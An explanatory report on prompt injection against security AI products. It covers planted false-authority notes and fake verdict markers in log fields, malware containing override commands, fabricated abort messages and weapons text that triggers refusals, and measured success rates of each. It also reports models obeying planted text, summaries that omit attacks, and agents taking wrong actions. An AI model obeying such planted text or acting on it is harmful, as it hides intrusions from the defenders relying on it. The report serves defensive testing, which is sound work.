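# Testing security AI products against manipulation, and using analyst feedback to check threat intelligence

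## What security AI products do, and where attackers and analysts meet them

Security AI products use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to do part of the reading in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. The products sort alerts, analyse suspicious files and write reports about attackers. Some of what they read comes from attackers, who can put text into an email, file or forum post solely to change the AI's conclusions. To find out whether a product is trustworthy, an organisation can attack it under test conditions. It can also have analysts (the people in a SOC or intelligence team who judge alerts, files and reports) check and correct its output.

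The argument for automation is the volume of alerts. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes SOCs that often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. For the share that are false alarms, it cites a figure near 99% from a qualitative study of analysts' views and 40 to 45% from industry reports. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) also says that the vast majority of alerts pose no actionable threat. Someone still has to triage the alerts, which means deciding whether to close an alert or pass it on for investigation.

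### From a reported email to a verdict

Suppose an employee receives what looks like a notification from DocuSign, a service for signing documents online, with a link that leads somewhere else. The employee presses the report button. In an organisation that runs Microsoft Defender, a suite of security software, that report raises an alert, and the alert starts Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent. (An agent in this sense is a language model that picks and runs software tools over several steps.)

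According to Microsoft, the agent assigns the alert to itself, analyses the email's body, opens links and attachments in a safe environment, examines screenshots, consults threat-intelligence feeds and searches the organisation's other security data for related activity. It then issues a verdict of malicious or benign. If the verdict is malicious, the incident stays open for an analyst, who sees a card with the verdict and the main evidence and can open a diagram of the agent's steps. If the verdict is benign, the agent marks the alert as a false positive and closes it.

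The agent also writes a paragraph in plain English explaining each verdict. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study, reprints two of these explanations. In one, the agent classifies a fake DocuSign notification as phishing because of its urgent wording and its link to an unrelated domain. In the other, it clears a marketing newsletter, citing the sender's domain, the branding, the unsubscribe options and the absence of suspicious requests. It notes that the sender had never written before and that the domain had no known reputation, but judges these facts too weak to change the verdict. There is no sign that this verdict was wrong, but the sender had chosen or written most of the evidence in favour of the email, and the agent gave less weight to the two facts outside the sender's control.

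### Three kinds of product

The Phishing Triage Agent is an alert-triage agent, and such agents read more than email. Microsoft has extended it, in preview, to cloud and identity alerts, such as a suspicious command inside a container or a burst of password guesses. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an equivalent that searches logs, interprets command lines, reconstructs which program started which, and looks up indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack such as file hashes, domains and network addresses. Google's agent ends the investigation early if the first look suggests low risk. Otherwise it continues, for 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most, and produces a verdict, a confidence level and a summary. By June 2026 it had investigated more than 5 million alerts, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review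 from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* explains that customers can use the verdict and confidence score to control later steps in an automated response. A wrong verdict may therefore have consequences before anybody reads it.

Designers differ on how readily such an agent should close an alert. CORTEX divides the work among several agents and escalates an alert if any one line of investigation finds reason to. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes an agent from the Chinese internet company Baidu that gradually closes more false alarms by itself, as long as it misses no high-risk alert in the data used to guide how it is revised.

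File analysers work more slowly. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype that receives a program with no information about its origin and decides whether it is malware. Ordinary tools first identify the file's type and structure and map the order in which its parts can run. The language model then examines the important functions one at a time, using decompilers (tools that turn machine code into something readable) and adding each finding to a "chain of evidence". A validator compares the claims in the draft report with that evidence and with statements from human experts. In one test case, the validator flagged a claim about anti-debugging code as unsupported, although the overall verdict of malicious was correct. Microsoft plans to use the system inside Defender, and *Project Ire* mentions detections strong enough to justify automatic blocking.

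Threat-intelligence writers tell defenders about attackers. Their output may be an indicator of compromise, the name of a technique, an attribution to a group, or a whole report. The agents described in Google's *Agentic User Guide* draw first on Google's curated intelligence, then on filtered public sources and, in certain cases, web search. They attach citations to each answer. Since March 2026 they have also drawn on forum posts, messages and pastes from the criminal underground (Google, 2026). A Microsoft agent combines news of attackers' activity with data on the customer's vulnerabilities and, by default, prepares a briefing every seven days for a chosen recipient.

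| Product | Inputs an attacker can write | Inputs an attacker cannot easily write | What a person normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert-triage agent | Email text, links, attachments; file names, user names and command lines that end up in logs | Records of staff and equipment; most of what the organisation's own sensors add, such as times | Verdict and explanation for alerts that stay open |
| File analyser | Almost the entire file, including names and text inside it | Tool settings, expert statements, records of earlier malware | Verdict and report, or only the fact that a file was blocked |
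| Threat-intelligence writer | Forum posts, pastes, web pages, and indirectly the articles that repeat them | The customer's own vulnerability data; curated reports, unless their sources were false | The finished text and its citations |

Logs can contain text written by outsiders, even though the organisation's own software creates them. The software copies in whatever an outsider typed, such as the user name in a failed login, and researchers have used such fields to mislead models that read logs. Systems that monitor underground forums have a related problem, because they rely on what criminals write. *Bringing dark web intelligence into the AI era* (Wood and Alldridge, 2026) gives the example of a criminal who offers access to an unnamed European retailer. Google's system identifies the likely victim from the revenue, region and login portals in the advertisement, all of which are the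 seller's own claims.

Attackers already write phishing emails to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which a single email carried a conventional lure for the employee and invisible text for the employee's AI assistant. The hidden text could make the assistant summarise the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how common the campaign was, and the target was an inbox assistant, not a SOC product. But an employee who reports such an email also sends the hidden text to the triage agent.

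### Why instructions and data run together

Barracuda's emails are an example of prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction or a trusted statement. The term dates from 2022. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruitment tool. The developer instructs a model to score each CV, and a candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text. The model receives the developer's instruction and the CV as one stretch of text.

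Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and values separately, because a database engine handles the two differently. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and it processes the developer's sentences and the attacker's in the same way. David C concludes that language models may never have the complete protection available against SQL injection.

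Developers can mark off the untrusted part with special characters or labels, and can train models to give instructions priority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these measures useful engineering practices that don't create a hard security boundary. One reason is that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in experiments for *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026).

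David C therefore advises designers to limit what a confused model can do, and passes on the rule of thumb that a model processing material from some party should have no more privileges than that party. The rule fits a triage agent badly, because the agent's job is to read strangers' emails and close alerts about them, and a malicious sender wants the alert closed.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can misdirect even an agent that ignores every planted instruction. For example, a note in a log might falsely claim that an administrator approved some activity. The note contains no instruction, but an agent whose task is to weigh evidence still has to decide how much to trust it.

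Attackers also fooled machine-learning detectors before language models arrived. An older statistical malware classifier turns a file into numbers, such as how often certain byte values occur or which system functions the program calls, and computes a score from them. To evade it, an attacker changes the file until the score falls below the alarm threshold, while keeping the program working. These changes need not mean anything to a reader. Prompt injection works through the meaning of text, so an attacker can leave the malicious code unchanged and add a sentence beside it. The possible damage is also wider, because the older classifier produces only a score, while an agent chooses its next investigative step and writes the explanation an analyst will read, and injected text can influence both. A list of forbidden phrases offers little protection, since an attacker can rephrase a sentence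 endlessly.

### Counting mistakes

If 120 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious, the base rate (the share of all items that are malicious) is 12%, close to the 11.88% that Bono found in a random sample of reports from live operations. In this example, the agent has 80% precision and 80% recall, as Bono's main experiment assumed. He describes these figures as close to Microsoft's internal measurements.

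| | Agent says malicious | Agent says benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Benign emails | 24 | 856 | 880 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The 24 malicious emails that the agent labels benign are false negatives, or misses. The 24 benign emails that it labels malicious are false positives. Recall is the share of malicious items that the agent labels malicious, here 96 of 120. Precision is the share of items labeled malicious that are malicious, which is also 96 of 120 here because there are as many false positives as false negatives.

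Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 95.2%. A program that labelled every email benign would catch no attacks and still be 88% accurate, and its accuracy would rise if attacks were rarer. Wood and Alldridge's statement that Google's system analyses millions of events a day "with 98% accuracy" therefore means little without a base rate, because if 2% of those events mattered, ignoring all of them would score the same. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of work on intrusion detection for industrial control systems, found that studies still report accuracy on heavily unbalanced data.

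Low base rates can also make false alarms outnumber real ones. If one event in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events will raise about ten false alarms for each real one. Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection in 2000, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still has no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

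*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for such problems, but warns that they mislead if the test contains too many malicious items. For example, on nearly 4,000 difficult files, Project Ire reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.26, with false alarms on 4% of benign files. These figures imply that roughly half the files were malicious. With the same recall and false-alarm rate on a stream that was 12% malicious, precision would drop to about 0.47, so more than half of the files it flagged would be benign. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested language models on one set of 50 true and 50 false alerts, a mixture few SOCs see.

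Small samples can also mislead. The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in Bono's corpus, but only 11 were malicious. An agent that catches 80% of malicious emails in the long run would still catch all 11 about one time in twelve.

Manipulation needs its own measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which a manipulation produces the output the attacker wants. The rate depends on whether testers count cases the agent already got wrong. Suppose they add misleading text to all 120 malicious emails above, and the agent now calls 72 of them benign. Counting all 120 emails gives a rate of 60%. But the agent had missed 24 of them before the text was added. If those 24 are still among the 72, the manipulation changed 48 of the 96 correct verdicts, a rate of 50%. Recall has halved from 80% to 40%, but accuracy has fallen only from 95.2% to 90.4%, so a manager who watched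 only accuracy might overlook the problem.

### Correct, robust, noticed

Three questions about a product are separate: whether its output is correct on ordinary inputs, whether it stays correct when someone manipulates those inputs, and whether a person would notice if it did not. A good answer to one is weak evidence about the others. Bono's corpus was a random selection of mail that Microsoft employees had reported, so the agent's score on it measures how well it handles ordinary mail. Baidu's rule against missing high-risk alerts covers the alerts its engineers have collected, but an attacker can write something that is not among them. An agent with mediocre recall could still be hard to manipulate if it relied mainly on records that outsiders cannot write.

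The workflow affects whether anyone notices a mistake as much as the AI does. When Microsoft's agent wrongly classifies a newsletter as malicious, the incident stays open, and an analyst can change the classification, give a reason and have the agent store the correction for similar emails. When the agent wrongly classifies an attack as benign, it closes the alert. Its explanation stays on file, but an analyst working through the open incidents has no particular reason to read it.

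## Instructions and false claims hidden in logs

An attacker can get text into a log without breaking into anything, for example by typing it as the username in a failed login or by sending it in a request to a web server. The visitor's software fills in the requested address, the label that identifies the browser (the user agent) and any form contents, and the server may copy any of these into its log.

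Applications record errors in particular detail. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues explain that a developer needs to see a failed request to know why it failed, so a well-designed application stores the user's input with the error message. Their automated tool sent 120 requests to a demonstration social network, with no inside knowledge of it, and planted text in 29 of the network's records. Cloud providers likewise record file names and user agents exactly as they receive them. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) point out that decoys, fake resources meant to attract intruders, increase the exposure. Intruders who can write to a decoy can put any text there and expect a defender to read it.

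An attacker who probes a website for SQL injection creates a log entry, and can include a false claim in the same request that the probe was an approved test. A defender who discards the entry to remove the claim also loses the evidence of the probe.

Planted text can also make a model misreport parts of the log that the attacker did not write. For *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a researcher at the security company LevelBlue planted text in the user agent of a web request and in the username of a failed login. Two language models asked to summarise the logs each reported a false source address, although the server had recorded the true one. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), from the security company Tenable, describes the weakness in a commercial product. Planted log text could make Google's assistant show a phishing link to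 the user who asked it to analyse the logs. Google has since fixed the flaw, according to SecurityWeek.

### Four kinds of text against one model

These demonstrations show that the manipulation is possible, but not how often it works. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured its success rate against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They assumed an attacker who can send traffic to public servers, has no password, and knows that a language model reads the logs but doesn't know its instructions. The model was asked to label a log entry, summarise it, or recommend a response. It had no tools, so the only possible damage was a wrong judgement.

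For each task, Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 log entries, 120 malicious and 80 benign. The malicious ones represented attacks such as SQL injection, logins with stolen passwords and data smuggled out through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. They then added text to one randomly chosen field of each malicious entry, always a field that an attacker could write. They tried four kinds of text:

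- Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions and call the entry benign.
- False claims of authority, posing as notes from a SOC administrator or team leader who had cleared the entry.
- Imitated structure, which copied the markers that close a log entry and followed them with what looked like a finished verdict.
- Commands made to look like encoded data. The words remained readable, so this was not a test of real encoding.

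Each kind was tested against four levels of defence. The first had no defence, and the program joined all the fields together and gave the model only a brief description of its role. The second, input separation, put each field between labelled tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third, filtering, added a program that replaced suspicious phrases before the text reached the model. The fourth, output restriction, kept the separation but not the filter, and limited the answer to a fixed set, such as three labels or three prewritten recommendations.

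Direct commands did not get the model to label any of the 120 malicious entries benign, whatever the defence. A simulated analyst based on older research had predicted a 92% success rate without defences. In the other two tasks, direct commands succeeded at most 15% of the time. Imitation encoding never worked. The table gives the attack success rates for the other two kinds of text.

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Separation | Separation and filter | Separation and restricted output |
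|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The 68% is 82 of 120 attacks. Pandey and Bhujang report no run with the malicious entries left unaltered, so the model might have missed many of them even without the manipulation. This is unlikely, because the model missed none when the logs contained direct commands. That check is imperfect, because a blatant command may itself have looked suspicious.

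Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 17.3% with separation, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with restricted output. These averages understate the risk, because half of the attacks hardly worked even without defences, and an attacker would soon stop using those. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from about 51% to 22.5% with the filter and 23.5% with restricted output. So restricted output does better overall only because it stops more direct commands, and the two defences are about equally good against the text an attacker would choose.

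### Summaries that leave out the attack

A summary can fail in more ways than a label can. Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as corrupted if it accepted the planted instruction, omitted the attack or reached a benign conclusion that the log contradicted. Without defences, imitated structure corrupted 96% of summaries but produced an explicit benign label in none of them. Instead, the model omitted the attack, described it more mildly or concluded that no action was needed. A monitor that searches summaries of suspicious entries for a benign label would have missed nearly all of these failures.

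The counts are somewhat uncertain. The one corrupted summary that Pandey and Bhujang print calls the traffic benign, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero unless the count covered only formal verdicts. Deciding whether a summary plays down an attack also takes more judgement than comparing two labels. But the drop from 96% to 27% with the filter is far larger than chance would explain.

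The same imitated structure changed only 17% of labels. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that summarising gives the model more to decide, such as which evidence matters and what to leave out, and that the model often treated a fake end marker followed by a verdict as a cue. An analyst who reads the summary instead of the log sees a fluent paragraph about web traffic, and nothing in it shows that the attack was left out. One remedy they propose is making the model cite the fields that support any benign judgement. Software could then reject citations to fields that an outsider can write.

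Pandey and Bhujang's model read one entry at a time, but many SOC summaries cover a batch. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports 2,250 runs with five small open models, in which a search step first picked the relevant log entries. The planted text was meant to get an attacker's email address into the summary as the contact for the incident. It succeeded in 60.4% of runs with one planted entry among 10 logs, but in no more than 14% of runs under any condition with 50 or 100 logs. In some of these larger batches, the search step never retrieved the planted entry, so those runs did not test the models' resistance to it. In others, the models read it every time and ignored it. Large batches still offer little protection in practice, because analysts investigating something suspicious usually narrow the search to a few records.

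### What restricting, filtering and masking can do

Restricting a model's output to a fixed list prevents it from passing on a phishing link or inventing a command. The model can still choose the wrong item, and the list has to include "benign". It reads the forged note before the restriction applies, so the note can still influence its choice.

The restriction seems to have made labels easier to manipulate. False authority succeeded 33% of the time with the restriction and 15% with separation alone, a gap too large to be chance in samples of 120. Pandey and Bhujang think that when the model has fewer answers to choose from, its deference to the claimed role leads it to label more cases benign. That is plausible, since a model that might have given an uncertain answer must now give a definite one, but they did not test the explanation separately.

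The same limitation applies to agents that act. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the model choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address or quarantining a file. Other software writes the command and checks its details. An attacker therefore cannot make the system run their own command, but may still influence which action the model picks and its target. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design, which checks that the model's answer is one of four approved actions. One of these is "none", so a model that wrongly concluded that nothing happened would pass the check.

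How well a filter works depends heavily on what it has to catch. Koutidis and colleagues used an extra model call to check whether a log entry contained an instruction. This raised the share of manipulated entries caught from 25% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary lines, but it also raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on their test machine. At that speed, 10,000 alerts handled one after another would take about 39 hours. A quicker version that sent only suspicious entries to the full filter caught 58% of manipulated entries.

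Most of their manipulated entries came from public collections of harmful requests, which look out of place in a log. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted text that mostly resembled ordinary repair advice. Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of 32 such entries and Google's caught none, although the filters flagged the same text without the log formatting.

The most thorough defence is to keep the attacker's words away from the model. Pasquini and colleagues replaced the value of every field they found that an outsider could write to with a neutral name, such as "User#12", and reused that name whenever the value recurred. None of their attacks worked after that. However, they were protecting agents that diagnose technical faults, which seldom need a visitor's exact words. Those words matter much more in a SOC, because the web address or form field often contains the attack itself. A possible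 compromise is to run an ordinary detection rule on the raw field and give the model only the result. The model would lose detail and would depend on the rule to recognise the attack.

### Newer models and agents with tools

Pandey and Bhujang measured their rates on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, using synthetic log entries that lack the truncated text and vendor-specific fields of real logs. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* classes GPT-4o-mini as lightweight and reports 98% accuracy for the stronger GPT-5 on one set of clean alerts, but that result doesn't measure how well GPT-5 resists manipulation. Other researchers have tested newer models and given them tools, but none of the experiments below measures how often a model wrongly dismisses an attack.

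Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials on fault-diagnosis agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which could read logs and run commands. The planted text gave a false explanation for the fault and suggested a harmful repair, such as downgrading to a vulnerable software version. The agents adopted the harmful repair in 90% of trials. When the researchers used ten standard injection commands instead, none succeeded, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in more than half of those runs. Pandey and Bhujang likewise found that false statements suited to the task often succeed where crude orders fail. Crude orders can also reveal an attacker, since honest visitors have no reason to type orders to an AI into a login form.

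*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) is the closest test to SOC work. Agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 each handled 40 simulated incidents and could isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Depending on the model, obvious planted commands succeeded in 0 to 7% of cases, and planted text tailored to the situation succeeded in 15 to 25%. Barnes counted a success when an agent acted on a detail, such as a domain name, that appeared only in the planted text. The test therefore measured wrong interventions, and its scoring did not penalize agents for leaving an attack alone. The agents intervened too readily even apart from the planted text. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of incidents. An agent like that may be harder to persuade to close an alert, but the experiment did not test this.

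Models differ greatly in how often they obey commands planted in logs. Shah had eight models debug cloud systems, with 32 planted log entries and five attempts at each. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Sonnet did issue other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials, compared with none in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text apparently still influenced it. Opus issued such commands about as often with harmless logs as with planted ones. Telling the models to report findings without making repairs cut the rate of word-for-word obedience below 2% for every model except Llama, which still obeyed in 30% of trials.

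Good overall scores on prompt injection tests are not enough to predict how a model will treat logs. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in chat, but more often when the text arrived through tools and outside content, which is how log text reaches an agent.

False authority may be easier to counter than other manipulations. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested an added paragraph telling models to prefer the original task's context when later additions contradicted it. In two scenarios with invented authority, successful attacks fell to zero, from 13 of 45 in one and 10 of 45 in the other. An attack aimed at a secret held in the session succeeded 18 times in 45 both with and without the paragraph. These scenarios did not involve logs, where the paragraph might help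 less because a forged note saying that an administrator approved a scan may contradict nothing the model already knew. To detect the forgery, the agent would need a record of real approvals that outsiders cannot write to.

### From one alert to a whole intrusion

A 68% success rate per alert can mean a much lower success rate per intrusion, because an intrusion can raise several alerts and one visible alert may be enough to start an investigation. Suppose an intrusion raises 20 alerts and a false claim of authority has a 68% chance of hiding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it hides all 20 is 0.68^20, or about 0.04%, and on average about six alerts would remain visible. If the intrusion raised only three alerts, the chance of hiding them all would be 31%.

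The 0.04% figure assumes that each alert is hidden independently of the others. This is doubtful, because the same model reads every alert under the same instructions, and the attacker can reuse the same text. Text that suits the product will probably work repeatedly. If it hides 99% of alerts in 60% of organisations and only 21.5% in the rest, the average is still 68% per alert, but the text hides all 20 alerts in about 49% of intrusions. In the extreme case, where the text hides either every alert of an intrusion or none, it hides all 20 in 68% of intrusions.

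The alerts may also share evidence. In the tests for *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a triage agent starts with one alert and retrieves the surrounding records itself. Agents that work this way could retrieve the same forged note while investigating several alerts, including alerts that contained no planted text. Some systems, such as that of Koutidis and colleagues, group related alerts before passing them to the model. If 20 alerts form one incident with one verdict, the attacker has to mislead the model only once.

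Results from repeated attacks on other systems also suggest that attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported on Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which included attacks on a system that the model operated through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 90% by the twelfth. Some test cases must have been much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts did little against those.

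Repeating the planted text can make the attack less likely to succeed. When Emerging Evaluations Project planted several copies of the text, rather than one, among 10 logs, the success rate fell from 60.4% to 13.6%, perhaps because the models began to treat the copies as noise. But the models saw all the copies together, and an agent that opens each alert separately might never notice the repetition. Many intrusions also leave traces that contain none of the attacker's words, such as a program starting on a laptop at an odd hour. Pandey and Bhujang's 68% figure does not apply to alerts based only on such traces.

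## Files written to mislead the AI that analyses them

An attacker who targets a file analyser writes almost the whole file, including names and text that have no effect on what the program does, whereas one who targets a log can usually write only a few of its fields. The main limit is that the file must still work. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) requires a disguised Windows program to remain a valid file that runs and keeps its malicious payload after any change.

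Programs are harder to alter than pictures. An attacker can fool an image classifier by adjusting every pixel slightly, but one wrong byte can stop a program from starting. Attackers therefore tend to add material without changing the working parts. The Windows program format has room for content that the computer never executes but that an analyser may still count as evidence.

### Evading statistical classifiers

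By 2018, academic researchers were attacking neural networks that classify programs from their raw bytes. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes the best-known attack on a commercial product, which exploited a weakness created by two features of Cylance's antivirus product. The product turned each program into about 7,000 numbers and computed a score from -1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign). Many of those numbers depended on whether the file contained particular strings (runs of readable text). The product also had a built-in list of exceptions, including one for a popular online game.

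Skylight Cyber added text from the game to malicious programs. The score of a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, rose from -852 to +999. The method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The researchers also ran altered programs on machines protected by Cylance, which blocked none of them.

Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), disputed part of this, writing that the method was not a universal bypass and defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect features with disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85%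 and the rate in Cylance's own tests as 50%, and notes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. The center expected the patch to stop the published text from working, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for similar attacks.

Classifiers still differ widely in how well they withstand added content. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 of them, all trained on the same 2017 collection of programs. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, scored 0.99 out of 1 for combined precision and recall on ordinary files, but 0.18 for robustness. The robustness score is based on the share of altered malware a model still detects as the alterations grow from a few bytes to megabytes. A model that treats programs as images scored 0.97 on ordinary files and 0.01 for robustness.

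The best performer was an older design, a set of decision trees that uses features chosen by experts. It scored 0.99 on ordinary files and 0.80 on robustness. Cylance's product also converted files into features before scoring them, so expert features alone don't explain the result. One difference is that Cylance's model checked for particular strings, while the decision trees use general statistics about a file's text. Models built to give mathematical guarantees against small changes reached 0.62 at most, although the researchers tested them only with files designed to fool other models.

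### Commands to call the file safe

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the program, which its author named Skynet. The program contained a passage instructing any AI that read the code to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the passage and continued the analysis.

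Skynet looked unfinished. It printed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere, and Check Point thought it might be an isolated component or an experiment. A malware author had therefore thought of misleading AI analysis by mid-2025, but there is no sign that anyone used the sample against a victim. The passage was also crude. It failed against two models, but better-written commands might work.

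Laboratory results also suggest that plain commands are weak attacks. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) put explicit commands into 35 Windows files that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had recognised as malicious. The model did not judge any of them benign. Pandey and Bhujang likewise found that direct commands in log entries never produced a benign label.

### Text that stops the analysis

An attacker may not need the AI to judge a file harmless if the file can keep the analysis from finishing. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac backdoor that steals browser data and saved passwords and lets its operator run commands. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, attributes it with high confidence to a North Korea-aligned activity cluster. The backdoor contains 38 fabricated system messages, formatted to look like notices from an AI analysis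 tool. They report an expired session, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures, along with false security warnings.

SentinelLABS concluded from the text of the messages that they are meant to make a model abort, shorten or refuse the analysis. It does not report testing them on a model, so their effect is unknown. In late June 2026, the static scanners on VirusTotal, which inspect files without running them, did not detect the program. This isn't evidence that the messages worked, because conventional scanners don't interpret text as a language model does.

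Other malware has stopped models more reliably by mentioning something that their safety filters forbid. June 2026 brought a new wave of Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals programmers' passwords and access keys and spreads through the public registries where they download software packages. Raj (2026), in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, describes six poisoned packages that attackers published in under a minute on PyPI, the main registry for Python. Each contained a large JavaScript file whose first 99 lines were a comment, which computers skip when they run a program. The comment was written to look like a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons, and the malicious code came after it.

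A malicious package can include a request about weapons so that the AI model scanning it refuses to answer. Many commercial models have a separate safety filter that monitors inputs and outputs. If the filter reacts to the weapons text, it replaces the model's answer with a refusal, and the scanner receives no verdict. If the scanner's code treats a missing verdict as a pass, the package gets through.

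Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested AI models on a Shai-Hulud sample of this kind for the security company JFrog. Anthropic's Claude refused to analyse it in every setup Cohen tried. Gemini refused when called through its programming interface, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running locally all read the whole file and reported the planted text and the hidden code. In the blocked runs, the model had already begun to describe the suspicious code when the filter erased its answer. So a product can fail to report malware that its model has recognised. Cohen used a single file, and expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters.

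It is unclear how common the trick is. A comparison by Zscaler lists it for the June wave of the worm but not for two earlier ones. SecurityWeek counted 471 malicious items across the campaign but did not say how many contained the text. The trick did not protect the six packages Raj describes for long. PyPI quarantined them all within half an hour, after a report from the security company Endor Labs. Pattern matching and behavioural rules still work on such files, and the danger is to "naive LLM-first triage systems", according to an analysis quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026). SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* attributes the analysis to researchers.

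This weakness is easier to fix than most forms of prompt injection, because the fix doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Cohen recommends treating a refusal as no result and sending the file to conventional analysis, an isolated test machine or a person. Text designed to manipulate an analyser is also a warning sign, though security researchers' test files may contain it too. An attacker could still create work by causing refusals, so an organisation that sends every refused file to an analyst needs a way to limit the queue.

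### A false account of the program

Researchers found Skynet, Gaslight and the weapons text in files that other people had created and uploaded. The evidence that a false but coherent account of a program can mislead a model comes from laboratory tests. Choi and colleagues took 50 malicious Windows files from a public malware collection and added text that presented each program as part of a legitimate security product. They left the executable code unchanged and the suspicious features visible to the analyser, but the added text gave an innocent explanation for those features.

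The analyser first used ordinary software to extract facts from each file, such as its structure, the system functions it could call and the readable text inside it. A language model then used these facts to classify the file as benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious, with a confidence value and a short explanation. Each model classified each altered file once.

Before any manipulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 35 of the 50 files malicious. Choi and colleagues measured the attack only on those 35. They defined two success rates:

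- The strict attack success rate is the number of files that changed from malicious to benign, divided by the number first judged malicious.
- The soft attack success rate is the number of files that changed from malicious to any other verdict, divided by the same number.

A file that drops from malicious to suspicious therefore counts as a soft success but not a strict one. The researchers repeated the test on 40 malicious Linux files, with the account adapted to Linux. The Linux rates are calculated over all 40 files.

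| Files | Model | Strict success | Soft success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 (85.7%) | 31 of 35 (88.6%) |
| Windows | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 (71.4%) |
| Windows | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 (42.9%) |
| Linux | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 of 40 (40.0%) | 18 of 40 (45.0%) |
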